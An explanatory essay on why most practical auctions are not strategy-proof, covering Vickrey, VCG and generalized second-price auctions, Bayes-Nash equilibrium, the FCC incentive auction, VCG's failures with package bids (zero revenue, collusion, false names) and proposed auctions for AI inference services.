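# Why practical auctions are rarely strategy-proof, and why equilibrium analysis is needed to predict bidding

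## Auction rules, truthful bidding and equilibrium

An auction is a way of selling or buying something in which bids determine who gets it and at what price. Auctions are about as old as written records. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020), which explained that year's award to the auction theorists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, begins with Herodotus's account of auctions in Babylon. Sellers now auction fish, cut flowers, government bonds, drilling rights, radio frequencies and advertising space. Auction theory, a branch of economics, studies how the rules of a sale affect the bids and, through them, the price and who wins.

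Much of the theory depends on whether bidders do best by bidding their true value, meaning what the item is worth to them. Economists call an auction strategy-proof if bidding one's true value is a best choice whatever the others bid. Such a bid is a dominant strategy, so the bidder need not guess what rivals will do. An auction that is not strategy-proof is manipulable, meaning that some bidder can sometimes gain by misstating a value.

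A bidder's "true value" for an item can be private or can depend on information that other bidders hold. A collector who wants a painting for the living room has a private value for it, because what other bidders know or think doesn't affect how much the collector enjoys looking at it. An oil company bidding for a drilling lease estimates the lease's value from its own seismic tests, and would revise that estimate if it saw a competitor's results. Most real sales involve both kinds of value, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that the textbook case, in which each bidder's value is private and statistically independent of the others', is rare in practice, especially where buyers care about resale. That case is still the natural place to start, because bidders with private values at least know what a truthful bid would be.

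The other simplification is that bids are sealed, so each bidder submits a bid without seeing the others, and the auctioneer opens them all together. A bidder with value v who wins and pays p gains v − p, and a loser pays nothing and gains nothing. The outcome is efficient if the items are allocated so that their total value to the winners is as high as possible.

### Payment rules

Suppose three bidders offer 10, 8 and 5 for a single item. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays 10. In a second-price auction, the same bidder wins but pays 8, the second-highest bid. The second-price auction is also called a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, the economist who analysed it in 1961.

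The first-price and second-price rules each have a close counterpart among open auctions. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, and deciding when to accept is the same problem as choosing a first-price bid. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, who pays roughly the price at which the last rival dropped out, so with private values it is equivalent to a second-price auction.

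Governments selling bonds, among others, have many identical units to sell, and the choice of rule widens. Take three units and three bidders, each of whom names a price for a first unit and a lower price for a second. Bidder 1 offers 10 and 7, bidder 2 offers 9 and 4, and bidder 3 offers 6 and 3. The three highest offers are 10, 9 and 7, so bidder 1 gets two units and bidder 2 gets one. What they pay depends on the rule:

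| Rule | Bidder 1 pays (two units) | Bidder 2 pays (one unit) | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 10 + 7 = 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Uniform-price | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Multi-unit Vickrey | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 | 16 |

In the discriminatory auction, winners pay their own winning bids. In the uniform-price auction, everyone pays the same market-clearing price. Here that is the highest rejected bid, 6, though some sellers use the lowest accepted bid instead. The last row uses Vickrey's rule for multiple units, under which a bidder who wins K units pays the sum of the K highest rejected bids from other bidders. For bidder 1, these bids are bidder 3's 6 and bidder 2's 4.

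The right-hand column would show that the discriminatory auction raises the most money only if people submitted the same bids under all three rules, and they have no reason to. Vickrey showed that, for a single item, the first-price and second-price rules yield the same revenue on average when bidders are risk-neutral and draw their values independently from the same distribution, because bidders lower their bids under the first-price rule.

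### When a truthful bid is the best bid

Parman's (2017) lecture slides, *Regulation of Markets*, divide the argument for truthful bidding in a second-price auction into cases based on the level of the highest rival bid. For example, a bidder might value the item at 10 and consider bidding 7.

- The highest rival bid is 5, below both figures. The bidder wins with either bid and pays 5 with either bid.
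- The highest rival bid is 8, between the two. A bid of 10 wins at a price of 8, for a gain of 2. A bid of 7 loses, and the gain is gone.
- The highest rival bid is 12, above both. The bidder loses either way.

So the low bid never helps, and in the middle case it hurts. Bidding too high also never helps and can hurt. A bid of 13 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 13, and then the bidder wins at a loss. If the highest rival bid is 11, for example, the bidder pays 11 for something worth 10. Vickrey explained in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* that this happens because the winner's own bid does not affect the price. It decides only whether the bidder wins, and a truthful bid wins exactly when winning is worth the price. The argument depends on Vickrey's assumption that bidders do not collude.

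In a first-price auction, the same bidder gains nothing by bidding 10 in any of the three cases, because winning means paying 10 for something worth 10. The bidder can profit only by bidding less, which is called bid shading. A lower bid increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely, so the best bid depends on what rivals bid. The best bid is just over 5 if the highest rival bid is 5, and just over 8 if it is 8. No single bid is best against both, so the first-price auction has no dominant strategy.

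Discriminatory auctions give bidders the same reason to shade their bids on every unit. In uniform-price auctions, winners do not pay their own bids, and the version that charges the highest rejected bid is strategy-proof if each bidder wants only one unit. It is no longer strategy-proof when a bidder wants two, because the bid for the second unit can raise the price of the first, as Vickrey noted in 1961. Suppose the bids in the table are everybody's true values. Bidder 1 then gets two units worth 17 for 12, a gain of 5. If bidder 1 drops the bid for the second unit to zero, bidder 3 takes that unit, the highest rejected bid falls from 6 to 4, and bidder 1 gets one unit worth 10 for 4, a gain of 6. Under the multi-unit Vickrey rule, bidder 1 would gain 7 by bidding truthfully and only 6 by giving up the second unit.

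### The VCG mechanism

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, working separately in the early 1970s on the financing of public goods, arrived at a payment rule that fits together with Vickrey's. The combination, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or VCG mechanism, also covers combinatorial auctions, in which bidders may bid on packages of different items. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe it in two steps. The auctioneer first finds the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

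pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − R₋ᵢ

Here W₋ᵢ is the highest total reported value that the other bidders could get if bidder i were absent, and R₋ᵢ is the total reported value they get in the chosen allocation. The second-price auction and the last row of the table above are both special cases. For example, if there is one item and the next-highest bid is 8, the winner has W₋ᵢ = 8 and R₋ᵢ = 0, and so pays 8.

For a case with packages, let there be two items, A and B, and two bidders.

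| | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Bidder 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 yields 6 + 5 = 11, more than any other allocation. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have won both items, worth 7 to bidder 2, instead of only B, worth 5. Bidder 1 therefore pays 7 − 5 = 2. Likewise, bidder 2 pays 9 − 6 = 3. The seller collects 5, but would have collected 11 from the same bids under a first-price rule.

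If bidder 1 now bids 12 for the pair, that beats 11, so bidder 1 wins both items and pays 7, the value bidder 2 loses. If the pair is worth 12 to bidder 1, the gain is 5, which is better than the 4 earned on A alone. If the pair is worth only 9, the inflated bid cuts the gain from 4 to 2.

The example is an instance of a general proof. Bidder i's gain is its true value for what it gets, minus the payment, which comes to

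vᵢ(xᵢ) + R₋ᵢ − W₋ᵢ

where xᵢ is the set of items that bidder i receives. Nothing that bidder i reports can alter W₋ᵢ, which depends on the others alone. What remains, vᵢ(xᵢ) + R₋ᵢ, is bidder i's true value plus the reported values of everybody else. If bidder i reports truthfully, that sum is exactly the one that the auctioneer maximises. A false report can only lead the auctioneer to maximise some other sum. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, and if everybody follows it the allocation is efficient.

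### Equilibrium when truth is not the best bid

In a manipulable auction, each bidder's best bid depends on the bids of others, whose best bids depend in turn on everybody else's. Vickrey compared this to a parlour game. Each player draws a card from their own deck, and the card shows the prize's value to that player. All the players know what is in every deck, but each sees only their own card. They then bid, and the highest bidder wins the difference between the value on their card and their bid.

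The composition of the decks is what economists call the prior: the probability distribution from which bidders' values are assumed to come. A strategy is a rule sᵢ that turns any value vᵢ that bidder i might have into a bid sᵢ(vᵢ). "Bid four-fifths of whatever the item is worth to me" is a strategy. A set of strategies, one for each bidder, is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no bidder, whatever its value, could expect to gain by bidding differently while the others keep to their strategies. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, write the condition as an inequality, which in slightly simplified notation is

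E[uᵢ(sᵢ(vᵢ), s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ); vᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ); vᵢ)]

for every bidder i, every value vᵢ and every alternative bid b. The function uᵢ is bidder i's gain, the subscript −i stands for all the other bidders, and E is the average over the others' values according to the prior. In the simplest first-price case, with two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is for each to bid half of its value.

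Equilibrium is a much weaker property than strategy-proofness. A dominant strategy is a best choice against every possible set of rival bids, whereas an equilibrium strategy is best only on average, and only if the prior is right and the other bidders follow their equilibrium strategies too. A bidder who has the wrong prior, or who faces opponents who bid differently, may do badly by following it.

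Exact equilibria are also hard to find, so researchers often settle for approximate ones. In an approximate (or epsilon) equilibrium, no bidder can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) distinguishes two versions. The stricter one, *ex interim*, limits the possible gain for every value a bidder might have, while the looser one, *ex ante*, limits only the average gain before bidders learn their values.

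Truthful bidding in the two-bidder first-price auction shows the difference between *ex interim* and *ex ante* approximate equilibrium. If both bidders bid their full value, both earn nothing. If one with value v instead bids b while the rival stays truthful, that bidder wins with probability b and expects to gain (v − b) × b. The best bid is b = v/2, which gives an expected gain of v²/4. This gain is 0.25 for a bidder whose value is 1 but only 0.01 for one whose value is 0.2, and its average over all values is one-twelfth, or about 0.08. Truthful bidding is therefore an *ex interim* approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.25 and an *ex ante* one with ε of about 0.08. Pieroth and Sandholm note that any set of strategies is an approximate equilibrium for some ε, so the label means little unless ε is given.

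### Two claims in one sentence

Pieroth, of the Technical University of Munich, and Sandholm, of Carnegie Mellon University, open their paper by stating that most auction mechanisms in practice are not strategy-proof, "so equilibrium analysis is required to predict bidding behavior." Many specialists would accept this without comment. Pieroth and Sandholm infer how bids must be predicted from a claim about the rules sellers use.

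Whether most practical auctions fail to be strategy-proof depends on how one counts them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judges English auctions to be probably the most common format, at least for single objects on platforms such as eBay, and with private values these are closely related to the second-price auction, which is strategy-proof. "Most" may therefore be wrong by number of sales. Pieroth and Sandholm are referring to first-price auctions, discriminatory auctions of government debt, and combinatorial auctions with first-price or core-selecting payments (core-selecting payments are meant to ensure that no group of bidders could strike a better deal with the seller on its own). The claim looks sound for sealed bids and for sales of many units or packages. Ausubel and Milgrom, who admire the VCG mechanism, call practical uses of Vickrey's design "rare at best".

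Sellers' reasons for passing over a rule that makes bidding so easy concern the revenue they expect, what they can explain to bidders, how far bidders trust them with confidential figures, and what happens when the same parties meet in the next auction. Knowing these reasons is not enough to predict how bidders will bid. Bidders in a first-price auction face the same problem whether the seller chose the rule for good reasons or out of habit.

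If an auction is manipulable, we can't safely predict that bidders will bid truthfully, but it does not follow that we should predict equilibrium bids instead. Vickrey observed that all that directly concerns a bidder is the probability distribution of the other bids. Someone who has watched a hundred similar sales may be able to estimate that distribution from past bids and choose a good bid without solving for an equilibrium. Past bids are less useful when the seller changes the rules, because bidders chose them under the old rules.

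## The case for strategy-proof auctions, and where they are used

In a strategy-proof auction, bidders who know what the items are worth to them don't need to study past bids or predict how rivals will behave, so they have no reason to spend money researching competitors. Ausubel and Milgrom list this first among the virtues of the VCG mechanism. In a first-price auction such spending can be worthwhile, because a bidder who knows roughly what rivals will offer can better judge how far below their own value to bid. Ausubel and Milgrom argue that this money is wasted for society as a whole, since the auctioneer can find the efficient allocation without it.

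Strategy-proofness also protects newcomers. Suppose again that two bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that one of them values the item at 0.8. If both bid truthfully in a second-price auction, that bidder expects to gain 0.32. In the equilibrium of the first-price auction, each bids half its value, so the same bidder offers 0.4, wins 80% of the time and also expects to gain 0.32. An expert therefore does equally well under either rule, but a newcomer who doesn't know the equilibrium can do much worse under the first-price rule. A bid of 0.8 earns nothing, and a bid of 0.2 wins only 40% of the time and earns 0.24 on average.

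The low bid can also give the item to the wrong person, because a rival who values it at 0.5 and bids 0.25 would win. Under a strategy-proof rule, efficiency does not depend on what bidders believe about one another, and the allocation stays the same even if their priors are wrong or differ. Bidders still have to realise that truthful bidding is best, which they do more reliably in some formats than in others.

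In *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, Varian and Harris (2014) draw on their work at Google to give another reason for sellers to want truthful bids. Some of Google's ads compete in several auctions with different rules, and Google often changes how it lays out ads on a page. A truthful bid, which is what a click is worth to the advertiser, remains correct despite these differences, while a shaded bid suits only the rules and layout for which the advertiser chose it.

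### Why the choice narrows to VCG

Truthful reporting is dominant in the VCG mechanism because it leads the auctioneer to maximise the sum on which the bidder's own gain depends. This argument holds whatever the items are and however bidders rank them. It also holds when the auctioneer rules out some allocations in advance. Ausubel and Milgrom give the examples of a government that limits how much spectrum one company may own, and a buyer that wants its suppliers' combined capacity to be at least twice the amount ordered. The proof does require that a bidder's report cannot change which allocations are allowed, and that the auctioneer finds the best allowed allocation.

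A seller who likes these properties but dislikes VCG prices has almost no alternative. In 1979, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, and also Bengt Holmström, published theorems showing that under weak assumptions VCG is the only mechanism of its kind. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version of Holmström's theorem for direct mechanisms, in which bidders report their values and the rules turn the reports into an allocation and payments. If truthful reporting is always a dominant strategy, the outcome is always efficient, and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, then the payments must be the VCG payments. The theorem's only condition on values is that the set of possible value functions includes zero and is "smoothly path connected", meaning roughly that any value function can change gradually into any other without leaving the set.

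An auction of a single item in which the highest rival value is 8 shows why. The winner's price cannot depend on the winner's own report, or winners would report whatever made it lowest. If the price were 8.5, a bidder with a value of 8.2 ought to win but would lose 0.3 by winning, and so would do better to report zero. If the price were 7.5, a bidder with a value of 7.8 ought to lose but could gain 0.3 by exaggerating. Only a price of 8 removes both incentives to misreport. The argument requires possible values close to 8 on either side, which the condition on value functions ensures. If the bidder's value could only be 0, 4 or 10, any price from 4 to 10 would work.

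### What the seller earns

Using VCG may not reduce the seller's revenue relative to other efficient mechanisms. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if bidders draw their value functions independently, and the same condition on those functions holds, VCG has the same expected revenue as every mechanism whose Bayes-Nash equilibria are always efficient and in which losers neither pay nor receive anything. They also cite a 1997 result by Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry that VCG raises at least as much on average as any other efficient mechanism that bidders would willingly enter and in which they would report truthfully in equilibrium.

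In the example with two bidders, the second-price auction raises the lower of the two values and the first-price auction raises half of the higher value, both of which average one-third. Independence matters because, if values are correlated, the seller can use one bidder's report as evidence about another's value, and can in principle extract more by offering each bidder a side bet on what the others report.

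These results compare VCG only with other efficient auctions. A seller who cares only about revenue can earn more by sometimes refusing to sell. If the seller in the example sets a minimum price of 0.5, the second-price auction raises about 0.42 on average instead of 0.33, although the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy, so in this simple setting, wanting more revenue is a reason to give up efficiency but not strategy-proofness. The revenue case against VCG comes mainly from package sales, where its prices can be very low.

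### Auctions in use

Strategy-proof auctions and their close variants have several large uses, although experts in the mid-2000s were pessimistic about VCG in practice. Ausubel and Milgrom wrote that its most general version "remains largely unused". Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, went further and argued that research had little practical value if it kept truthful bidding a dominant strategy while compromising on VCG's other problems.

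The most familiar examples are English auctions and eBay. An eBay bidder can enter a maximum and let the site bid just enough to stay ahead, so the winner pays roughly the second-highest maximum. Ausubel and Milgrom nevertheless classify these as dynamic auctions, because bidders can raise their maximum later. This weakens the case for truthful bidding. If a rival responds to an early bid by bidding higher, the early bidder would have done better to wait. Many eBay bidders do wait until the last minute, which is known as sniping and would be pointless if everybody entered their true maximum at the start and left it there.

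Online advertising has come closer to the full VCG mechanism. In February 2002, Google began selling search ads through a generalized second-price (GSP) auction, which assigns slots in order of bids, with the most prominent slot going to the highest bidder. Each advertiser pays per click the bid of the advertiser just below. Despite its name, the GSP auction is not strategy-proof. Suppose that the top slot brings 100 clicks and the second slot 80, and that three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 3. If all bid truthfully, the first advertiser pays 8 per click and gains 200. If it bid 7 instead, it would drop to the second slot, pay only 3 per click and gain 560. Under VCG, it would pay 400 in total for the top slot, which is the value the other two lose because of its presence, and gain 600. Dropping to the second slot would still bring it 560, so it does better by bidding truthfully.

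A few months after the launch, Eric Veach, the engineer who had designed most of the GSP auction, devised a truthful alternative, which Varian recognised as VCG. Google considered switching that summer but decided against it. According to Varian and Harris, the existing auction was growing so fast that it took up the engineers' time, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to raise their usual bids. The last problem was serious because VCG charges less for the same bids, 400 instead of 800 for the top slot in the example. Once bids had adjusted, the difference in revenue should in theory have been small, since the lowest-revenue GSP equilibrium raises exactly as much as VCG.

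Google returned to VCG in 2012 for contextual ads, which it matches to the text of the page where they appear. By then it wanted to do more than rank ads. Showing one highly relevant ad in a large format, for example, can attract more clicks than showing four ordinary ones. VCG sets a price for that choice, but the GSP auction gives no clear price. The system went live late that year. Varian and Harris describe it as reasonably close to a pure Vickrey auction, with many special cases that made it harder to build than the theory suggests. They report that it seemed to be working well and that Facebook was also using VCG for its ads.

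It is less clear whether Meta, Facebook's owner, still uses VCG. In its *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, Meta tells advertisers to bid the most they are willing to pay for a result, and adds that the actual cost is usually around that amount or less. This is sensible advice under VCG, but the page gives no payment formula, so it doesn't establish that Meta still uses it.

A strategy-proof rule spares bidders the work of studying their rivals only if they know that the rule applies, and online advertisers often don't. According to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026), advertisers may know little about how the big platforms' proprietary auctions work, and a strategy that is ideal for a first-price auction is a poor one for a second-price auction. AdExchanger's *The MRC Wants Ad Tech to Get Honest* reports that platforms seeking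 the council's seal of approval must now disclose whether they run a first-price, second-price or modified second-price auction.

The US incentive auction of 2016–17 was a rare case of a government using strategy-proof rules on a large scale. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted to buy licences from television stations, move the remaining stations onto fewer channels, and sell the freed spectrum to mobile operators. It could not use VCG for the purchase, because no computer could find the best way of fitting stations onto channels without interference. *Discovering Auctions* (Teytelboym, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains why approximate answers are not good enough for VCG. Each payment is the difference between two large totals, so a small error in either total can exceed the payment itself. If the other bidders could get 1,000 without a bidder and 995 with it, the bidder should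 pay 5. A computer that finds only 990 for the first total, which is 1% too low, would set a payment of −5. With such errors, truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy.

Paul Milgrom and colleagues designed a descending clock auction instead. The FCC offered each station's owner a price that fell from round to round, and the owner could quit at any point and keep the station on the air. The price fell only while the FCC could still find a channel for that station. Once it could not, the price froze and the owner sold at that price. Suppose a licence is worth $20 million to an owner with only one station. Quitting at $30 million would forfeit a profit if the price was going to freeze at $25 million, and staying in below $20 million would risk a sale at a loss. The owner should therefore stay in until the price reaches $20 million, whatever the other owners do. An owner of several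 stations could have reason to withdraw one to get a better price for another.

The auction moved 70 MHz of spectrum to mobile broadband, paid broadcasters $10 billion and left $7 billion for the US Treasury, according to Teytelboym and colleagues. The FCC also used VCG pricing in the assignment stage, where mobile operators that had already bought generic blocks of spectrum bid for particular frequencies. VCG's low prices, which deter other sellers, suited the FCC because it wanted as little revenue as possible to shift from the main sale to the assignment stage.

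VCG is therefore rarely used in one-off sales of valuable packages, but it may not be rare among auctions in general. An advertising platform may hold an auction each time it fills a slot, so a few platforms can hold more auctions than all the world's spectrum and bond sellers combined. Advertising also suits VCG unusually well. An advertiser can describe its interests with one number, the value of a click, and Varian and Harris found that most of the standard objections to VCG didn't apply to their case. Those objections matter most when some bidders don't see the items as substitutes, for example because one licence is of little use to them without another.

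### Proposals for AI services

Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* that recent work on markets where AI agents bid to answer users' prompts has largely favoured second-price and VCG auctions, which are strategy-proof.

One such design addresses a problem with how companies charge for language models. Users pay for the computation a model performs, so a provider can profit by using more computation than the improvement in the answer is worth. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. One provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1. The cheaper mode creates more value, $1.15 after costs against $0.80. But if the provider charges 25% more than its costs and its only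 rival is much worse, it wins the user either way and earns more from the expensive mode.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The user pays the winner according to how much more value it offers than the runner-up. In the example, the rival's best offer at cost would leave the user with $0.50 of value. The first provider can keep any value it creates beyond that $0.50, which is $0.65 in the cheap mode and $0.30 in the expensive one, so it chooses the cheap mode. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) uses a similar auction to get providers to bid their best estimate of what a query will cost them, and finds that users could pay more or less than under today's fixed prices.

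*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applies VCG to the queue that forms when a language model has more requests than it can serve at once. Users bid for an earlier place. A server saves work by handling requests with the same opening text together, so the auction allows only orderings that keep such requests together, and picks the one with the most value to users according to their bids. A bid counts in full if its request comes first in the queue, not at all if it comes last, and proportionally in between. VCG payments are usually computed by imagining that a bidder is absent, but here that would change which orderings are possible, and the platform would end up owing some users money. Harris and colleagues instead leave the user's requests in the queue and set that user's bids to zero. In their tests, the auction left the average wait for a response almost unchanged.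 When request values were independent, it raised the total value to users by 12% to 18.6% over an ordering that ignored bids.

A strategy-proof rule spares bidders from having to form beliefs about one another, but the designer may still need a prior over their costs. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a mechanism that divides the steps of a larger task among model providers, who report their own costs. Among truthful mechanisms that cover providers' costs, it minimises the user's expected payment, but only if those costs are independent and the designer has the right probability distribution for them. Trivedi and colleagues depart from the trend by arguing for first-price auctions in these markets, where they expect competition between similar models to limit the harm from shading.

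## Why VCG fails when bidders want packages

Some items are worth more together than apart. A mobile operator that needs licences in two neighbouring regions to offer a service may have little use for just one. If the government sells the licences separately, the operator could pay a high price for the first and then lose the second. Package bids remove that risk. The Government of Canada's *700 mhz spectrum auction process results* (2014) describes this as a benefit of package bidding in its sale, where no company could win only some of the licences its business plan required.

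Economists call such items complements. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a rise in the price of one never makes the bidder want less of another. VCG is strategy-proof whether items are complements or substitutes, but its prices can be strange when even one bidder sees the items as complements.

### Two valuable licences sold for nothing

*Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) gives the standard example. A government is selling two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 would pay up to $2 billion for the pair but nothing for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 each want only one licence and would pay up to $2 billion for it.

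The efficient allocation gives one licence each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of $4 billion. VCG charges bidder 2 the loss that its presence causes the others. Without bidder 2, the most the others could get is $2 billion, whether the pair goes to bidder 1 or one licence goes to bidder 3. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still gets a licence worth $2 billion. Bidder 2 therefore pays 2 − 2 = 0. By the same calculation, bidder 3 pays nothing, so the government gives away both licences.

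Together, bidders 2 and 3 have deprived bidder 1 of a pair of licences worth $2 billion. But VCG calculates the cost each winner imposes on other bidders separately, taking the other winner's presence as given. Once bidder 3 has one licence, the other is useless to bidder 1, so bidder 2 can take it at no cost to anyone.

If the government had instead sold the two licences as a single unit, three bidders would each have paid up to $2 billion for it, and an ascending auction should have reached that price. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this fault alone enough to rule out VCG for most practical purposes. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (Bünz, Lubin and Seuken, 2022) adds that the outcome is unfair to bidder 1, who offered money and lost to rivals who paid nothing, and that no government could defend selling public property on such terms.

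A reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept, only partly solves the problem. With a reserve of $0.5 billion per licence, bidders 2 and 3 would pay $0.5 billion each, and the government would still collect only half of what bidder 1 offered. A reserve of $1 billion per licence would bring in the full $2 billion, but the government would have to choose it before seeing any bids. If bidder 1 turned out to be the only bidder and valued the pair at $1.8 billion, neither licence would sell.

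### Revenue that falls as bids rise

In this example, bidder 3's entry hurts the seller, whereas in an ordinary auction of one item another bidder can only help. Without bidder 3, bidders 1 and 2 tie at $2 billion, and the winner pays that amount. The table shows what happens as bidder 3 enters and offers more for a licence, while the other two bid as before (figures in billions of dollars).

| Bidder 3 offers | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 3 pays | Seller receives |
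|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every extra dollar that bidder 3 offers costs the seller a dollar. Bidders 2 and 3 must together outbid bidder 1's $2 billion, so the more bidder 3 offers, the less bidder 2 has to pay. Bidder 3 always pays zero, because bidder 2's offer is enough to match bidder 1's. The seller therefore has a reason to disqualify bidder 3.

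### Collusion, false names and mergers

Losing bidders can exploit this pricing rule by colluding. Suppose that bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each. If everybody bids truthfully, bidder 1 wins the pair and pays $1 billion. But if bidders 2 and 3 agree to bid $2 billion each, the bids are the same as in the original example, and each gets a licence for nothing. They gain $1 billion between them. The government loses $1 billion in revenue, and the licences go to companies that together value them at half of what bidder 1 does.

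This is consistent with the proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, because the proof covers only one bidder changing its bid alone. If bidder 2 bids $2 billion while bidder 3 bids its true $0.5 billion, bidder 2 wins but pays $1.5 billion for something worth $0.5 billion, so the plan requires trust. Unusually, the conspirators are bidders who would otherwise lose. In a second-price auction of one item, losers can't profit by conspiring against the winner, because they would have to pay at least the winner's bid, which is more than the item is worth to any of them.

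A bidder with no partner it can trust can pose as two bidders. Suppose a single company replaces bidders 2 and 3, and values one licence at $0.5 billion and both at $1 billion. Under its own name, it would have to pay $2 billion to win both. If it registers as two companies, each bidding $2 billion for one licence, it wins both, pays nothing and gains $1 billion. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara, who first studied this strategy, called it false-name bidding. It works only if the auctioneer cannot tell who the bidders really are, so it is a greater danger in an anonymous online auction than in a sale where a regulator checks who owns each applicant.

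Pieroth and Sandholm list low revenue and collusion among VCG's main drawbacks in package auctions, citing a 2006 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Sandholm for both. In the worst cases, colluders can win everything and pay nothing, however many honest bidders there are and however much they offer. Suppose a seller has 20 licences and every honest bidder wants a package of at least two. Twenty colluders, or one company using 20 names, bid for one licence each, and each of these bids is larger than all the honest bids put together. The colluders win all 20 licences. If any one colluder were absent, one licence would be left over, but no honest bidder wants a single licence. VCG therefore charges each colluder zero, because its presence deprives no other bidder of anything.

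Even when everybody bids truthfully, VCG can distort decisions that companies make before the auction. With the original values, suppose bidders 2 and 3 could merge and run the two licences together, raising their combined value from $4 billion to $4 billion plus X. As separate companies, they pay nothing and gain $4 billion between them. The merged company would have to outbid bidder 1, so it would pay $2 billion and gain $2 billion plus X. They will merge only if X is more than $2 billion, so they would forgo a merger that would create $1 billion of value.

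### What the core requires

Zero revenue is too little for the government, but judging less extreme cases requires a standard for how much is enough. Ausubel and Milgrom use the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group of participants could do better by leaving the auction and trading among themselves.

To state this exactly, let L be the set of all participants, including the seller, and let S be any group of them. Let w(S) be the highest total value that the members of S could create by trading only with one another. Without the seller there is nothing to trade, so w(S) is then zero. If πₗ is participant l's profit, and the seller's profit is the revenue, the outcome is in the core when

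Σₗ∈L πₗ = w(L), and Σₗ∈S πₗ ≥ w(S) for every group S.

The first condition means that the participants share all the available value, which requires an efficient allocation. The second means that every group earns at least what it could earn by itself. A group that could earn more by itself blocks the outcome.

In the example, the government and bidder 1 block the VCG outcome. Together they could create $2 billion of value by trading the pair of licences, but the auction leaves both with nothing. Both would be better off if bidder 1 bought the pair from the government for $1 billion. In any core outcome, bidders 2 and 3 win the licences and pay at least $2 billion in total, with neither paying more than $2 billion. Each could pay $1 billion, or one could pay $2 billion and the other nothing.

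Ausubel and Milgrom justify the core as a competitive standard by imagining two or more brokers who compete to hire the participants. A broker earns the value that its recruits create together, minus their wages. The core profits are exactly the wages at which no broker loses money or could profit by hiring a different group. In this sense, revenue below the core is lower than a competitive market would produce.

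Their central theorem about VCG is that each bidder's VCG profit is the highest profit the bidder can earn in any core outcome. Bidder l's VCG profit is w(L) − w(L − l), the amount by which its presence raises the total. If it earned more, the other participants would be left with less than w(L − l), which they could create without it, so they would block the outcome. Bidder l can always earn exactly this much in the core, because the outcome where the seller takes w(L − l) and all the other bidders earn zero is a core outcome.

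The VCG outcome can fall outside the core because VCG gives every bidder its best core profit at once. Bidder 2's best core outcome is to pay nothing while bidder 3 pays $2 billion, and bidder 3's best is the reverse. VCG lets both of them pay nothing, and that outcome is not in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom show that, in general, all the bidders prefer the VCG outcome to every other core outcome if it is in the core, and VCG revenue is strictly lower than in any core outcome if it is not. Later designers have used this result to write payment rules that raise the winners' payments just enough to reach the core.

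### When the items are substitutes

All these faults disappear from the example if the licences are substitutes for bidder 1. Suppose bidder 1 values each licence at $1 billion whether or not it gets the other, so it still values the pair at $2 billion. Bidder 2's presence now deprives bidder 1 of a licence worth $1 billion, and so does bidder 3's, so each pays $1 billion. The government receives $2 billion, which is enough to put the outcome in the core. If bidder 3 stays away, revenue falls to $1 billion instead of rising. Two losing bidders who each value a licence at $0.5 billion would have to pay $1 billion each to win, so they can't gain by colluding, and one company can't gain by bidding under two names.

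Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the items are substitutes for every bidder, the VCG outcome is always in the core, adding a bidder never reduces revenue, losing bidders cannot profit by colluding, and no bidder can profit by bidding under false names. When the items are identical units, such as bonds from a single issue, this condition means that each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

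The proof rests on how much a bidder adds to the value that a group can create. A new bidder takes some of the items, leaving fewer for the others. If the items are substitutes, the remaining items become more valuable to the group, just as a price rise for one product increases demand for its rivals. The larger the group, the more value it loses by giving up items to a newcomer, so a bidder adds less to a large group than to a small one. In the original example, the opposite happens. Bidder 3 adds nothing to a group of the government and bidder 1, which can already create $2 billion. If bidder 2 joins first, bidder 3 adds $2 billion, because the two small bidders can then use both licences.

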